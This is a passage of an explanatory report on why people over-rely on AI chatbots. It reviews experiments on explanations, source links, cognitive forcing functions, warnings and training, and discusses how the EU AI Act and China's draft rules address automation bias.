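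In one study, nineteen people, nearly all of them graduate students, each considered one question. They saw one GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences marked in colour. After each version, they rated their trust in the model, how human it seemed and how much work the task took. None of these ratings differed significantly. A study this small could have missed all but large effects, and it did not record how many wrong answers people accepted or right ones they rejected.

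The interviews suggest that the effect might be hard to predict because participants interpreted variation in the model's answers differently. One participant who saw the answers to a logic puzzle disagree decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". But a participant with a different question thought that varied answers showed how much the model knew. Another found variation more human-like, because a person who answers the same question ten times also changes the wording.

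Choosing the most common answer would not have solved the puzzle, because eight of the ten answers that the paper reproduces begin by naming Keira. Asking a model the same question repeatedly exposes a mistake only if the model makes it only some of the time. If the housing association's chatbot had swapped the digits in 34 by chance, most of ten summaries would contain the right figure and a wrong one would stand out. If it had taken the north block's figure from the wrong row of a table, all ten might contain 43. The matching summaries could then make the error more convincing, since several participants said they trusted a model more when its answers matched.

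### Making checking easier

People may accept wrong answers because checking takes more effort than it seems worth. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) built a theory on this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. A user can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer or accept it without checking. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks an error. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes verifying much easier. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, which could be why the explanations did not help.

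To test the theory, the researchers ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to find their way out of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The suggestion was right 80 per cent of the time in most experiments. Some participants also saw the AI's route. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

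| What participants saw | Maze | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route, compared with no route | Easy (10 × 10 squares) | No difference |
| Highlighted route, compared with no route | Medium (25 × 25) | No clear difference |
| Highlighted route, compared with no route | Hard (50 × 50) | Lower |
| Highlighted route, compared with written directions | Medium and hard | Lower |
| Written directions ("left, up, right…"), compared with no route | All | No difference |
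| Route that turned blue after crossing a wall | Hard | 0% |

The results mostly fit the theory. A highlighted route saved little effort in a small maze but a lot in a large one. Written directions contained the same information, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step. The zero in the last row comes from only 15 people, but it suggests people rarely accept an answer they can see is wrong. Larger bonuses for right answers also lowered overreliance.

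In the last experiment, 76 people could give up part of a 100-credit reward in exchange for an explanation. They would give up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions. People therefore valued explanations most when these saved them effort, as the theory predicts.

Vasconcelos and colleagues did not report how often people rejected correct suggestions. However, highlighted routes raised overall accuracy in the hard mazes, so any increase in such rejections was too small to cancel the benefit. This makes sense because people can see whether a highlighted route runs into a wall, which makes correct suggestions as easy to confirm as wrong ones are to reject.

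Few chatbot explanations make a mistake visible the way the highlighted route does. A sentence such as "The survey shows that 43 per cent of tenants have damp" doesn't. The closest equivalent would be a link that opens the survey at the right row of the damp table. If the link cut the time for looking up a figure from a minute to six seconds, checking an internal note would become worthwhile at an error rate of about 0.11 per cent, down from 1.1 per cent.

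### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, and many now add links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the two features separately. They gave 308 people in the United States eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. The answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both, or neither.

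| Theta's reply | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 32.8% |
| With explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% |
| With links | 68.2% | 26.6% |
| With explanation and links | 76.9% | 20.1% |

Overreliance is high in every row partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own, so the differences between rows are more informative than the overall level. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Links made people accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones.

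Links alone led to the least overreliance, but adding an explanation led to the least underreliance. The better choice depends on q, the share of answers that are right. Links with an explanation produce more correct decisions than links alone when

79.9 × q + 23.1 × (1 − q) > 73.4 × q + 31.8 × (1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 57 per cent. Most chatbots are right far more often than that on everyday questions. A company that counts only correct decisions would therefore keep the explanations, even though its employees would accept more of the errors that remain.

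Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and participants opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who did not. More careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT while a researcher asked them to think aloud, and they opened sources 64 per cent of the time. People may check more when someone is watching. The online participants also described the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility. The links in the experiment were real and relevant, but links that do not support an answer could make it look better supported than it is.

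Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent when it did not. Only three explanations contained a contradiction, and they belonged to different questions from the rest, which may explain some of the gap. The researchers suggest software that highlights contradictions. They could not tell whether this would also make people reject right answers, because no right answer in their experiment came with a contradictory explanation.

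### Making users think first

An easy check helps only if the user does it. A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that interrupts users before they quickly accept an answer and makes them think about the task. Hospitals use checklists and required pauses before a diagnosis for the same purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. In the ordinary designs, these appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, people had to decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows the results for picking the right ingredient to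 remove.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong suggestions | | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing lowered overreliance, but people still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the table implies how people did when the suggestion was right:

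ordinary designs: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72%

forcing designs: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67%

Forcing probably also made people reject some right suggestions. People decided correctly 19 percentage points more often when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but about 5 points less often when it was right. If these effects stayed the same for a better AI, forcing would reduce the number of correct decisions once the AI was right more than about 80 per cent of the time. If accepting a wrong suggestion is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, that threshold rises to about 95 per cent. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, but they suggest that an office with a good chatbot should use forcing only for figures where an error would be serious.

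Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When a suggestion was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses software by asking employees what they prefer could therefore choose the version that leads to the most overreliance.

The benefit was also uneven. Among people who said they enjoy demanding mental work, forcing cut overreliance from 77 to 57 per cent. Overreliance fell from 50 to 37 per cent among the others, but that drop was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only when it is likely to improve the decision, partly because people may avoid software that slows them down every time.

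Forcing designs have not always worked. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding mental work.

A test with AI-written drafts also gave weaker results than the meal experiment. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI work on five office writing tasks. For each task, GPT-4o had produced a step-by-step plan and a draft. The researchers planted errors in three of the five tasks. Before giving final feedback, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind each step of the plan, and another answered questions about what would happen if a step changed. A third group answered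 both kinds of question, and a fourth answered none.

People who answered questions about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who answered what-if questions accepted the most. This was the only significant difference between groups, so the experiment doesn't show that either type of question reduced overreliance compared with asking no questions. Underreliance did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

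A further analysis, which adjusted for participants' traits, is hard to interpret. The assumptions group had the highest accuracy in the raw results but the lowest in this analysis. The analysis also reverses which tasks people found hard, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers.

Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, although the people who answered them accepted more flawed drafts than anyone else. Ghosh and colleagues think questions about assumptions work better for reviewing a plan because they draw attention to what the AI has taken for granted. For the tenant summary, such a question might be "Does the damp figure cover all tenants or only the north block?" An employee would have to open the survey to answer it.

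### Warnings and training

A warning is easy to add, and many chatbots already display a line saying that they can make mistakes. In a 2024 experiment, Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson tested a disclaimer and two other remedies on 400 people. Participants answered logic questions or estimated quantities in pictures, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. The remedies reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which suggests that people also made less use of good advice.

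Training can increase overreliance if it teaches people only how to use a tool. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem on which the researchers expected GPT-4 to mislead people. About 84 per cent of the consultants who worked without AI solved it, compared with 70 per cent of those who used GPT-4 without training and 60 per cent of those who used it after an introduction to writing prompts.

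Training about the machine's failures has had better results, at least with older automation. In a 2000 flight-simulator study, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some participants about automation bias. These participants followed fewer wrong instructions, but they missed as many problems as the others when the automated aid gave no prompt. Crews of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so adding a second reviewer does not necessarily reduce errors.

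Seeing an automated aid fail may reduce overreliance more than being told that it can fail. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Elin Bahner and colleagues let some participants see an aid fail during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely. The housing association could copy this by giving new staff a practice summary with a few wrong figures and then showing them which ones they missed. Both experiments focused on failures, so they offer little evidence on whether such training makes people reject correct advice.

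### Who can apply each remedy

Ibrahim and colleagues group the remedies for overreliance by whether they change the model, the system around it or the user. They argue for these remedies without testing them, but the grouping makes clear who would have to carry out each one.

| Level | Examples | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training that rewards honest expressions of doubt and discourages flattery | The developer |
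| System | An extra click before an important decision, a statement of the chatbot's limits, no typing animation | The developer or the company that builds the product |
| User | Lessons and games about how AI fails, plain summaries of what a model does well and badly | Employers, schools and public bodies |

Changes to the model reach every user and require no effort from them, but the housing association can't change the model. It can make a system change by choosing a product that links each figure to the survey, and it can train its staff. System changes have the best experimental support of the three approaches, because links to sources and easily checked explanations reduced overreliance without a matching rise in underreliance. User training depends on people remembering it when they are in a hurry. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that education achieves less and less if the product encourages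 overreliance.

They also argue that regulators can't enforce rules against overreliance without a way to measure it. They propose comparing drafts with final texts, recording whether users check anything, and planting errors to see whether users catch them.

### Legal rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the Act calls "automation bias". For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

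These duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Awareness may not be enough, since Skitka's students followed wrong instructions from an aid they knew could fail. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in 2025 that the Act puts too much weight on awareness and the supplier, and does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias. They recommend that the technical standards for applying the Act draw on research into how people use AI.

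China has addressed human-like cues more directly. In December 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would require providers to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI, remind them if they show signs of dependence, and prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

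The Chinese draft is mainly about emotional dependence and addiction. Reminding people that a chatbot is a machine may do little to make them check its figures, since people also over-rely on aids that are obviously machines. The draft probably would not cover a chatbot that only summarises tenant surveys, because such a chatbot does not offer emotional interaction. Article 14 probably would not cover it either, because summarising a survey is not normally a high-risk use.
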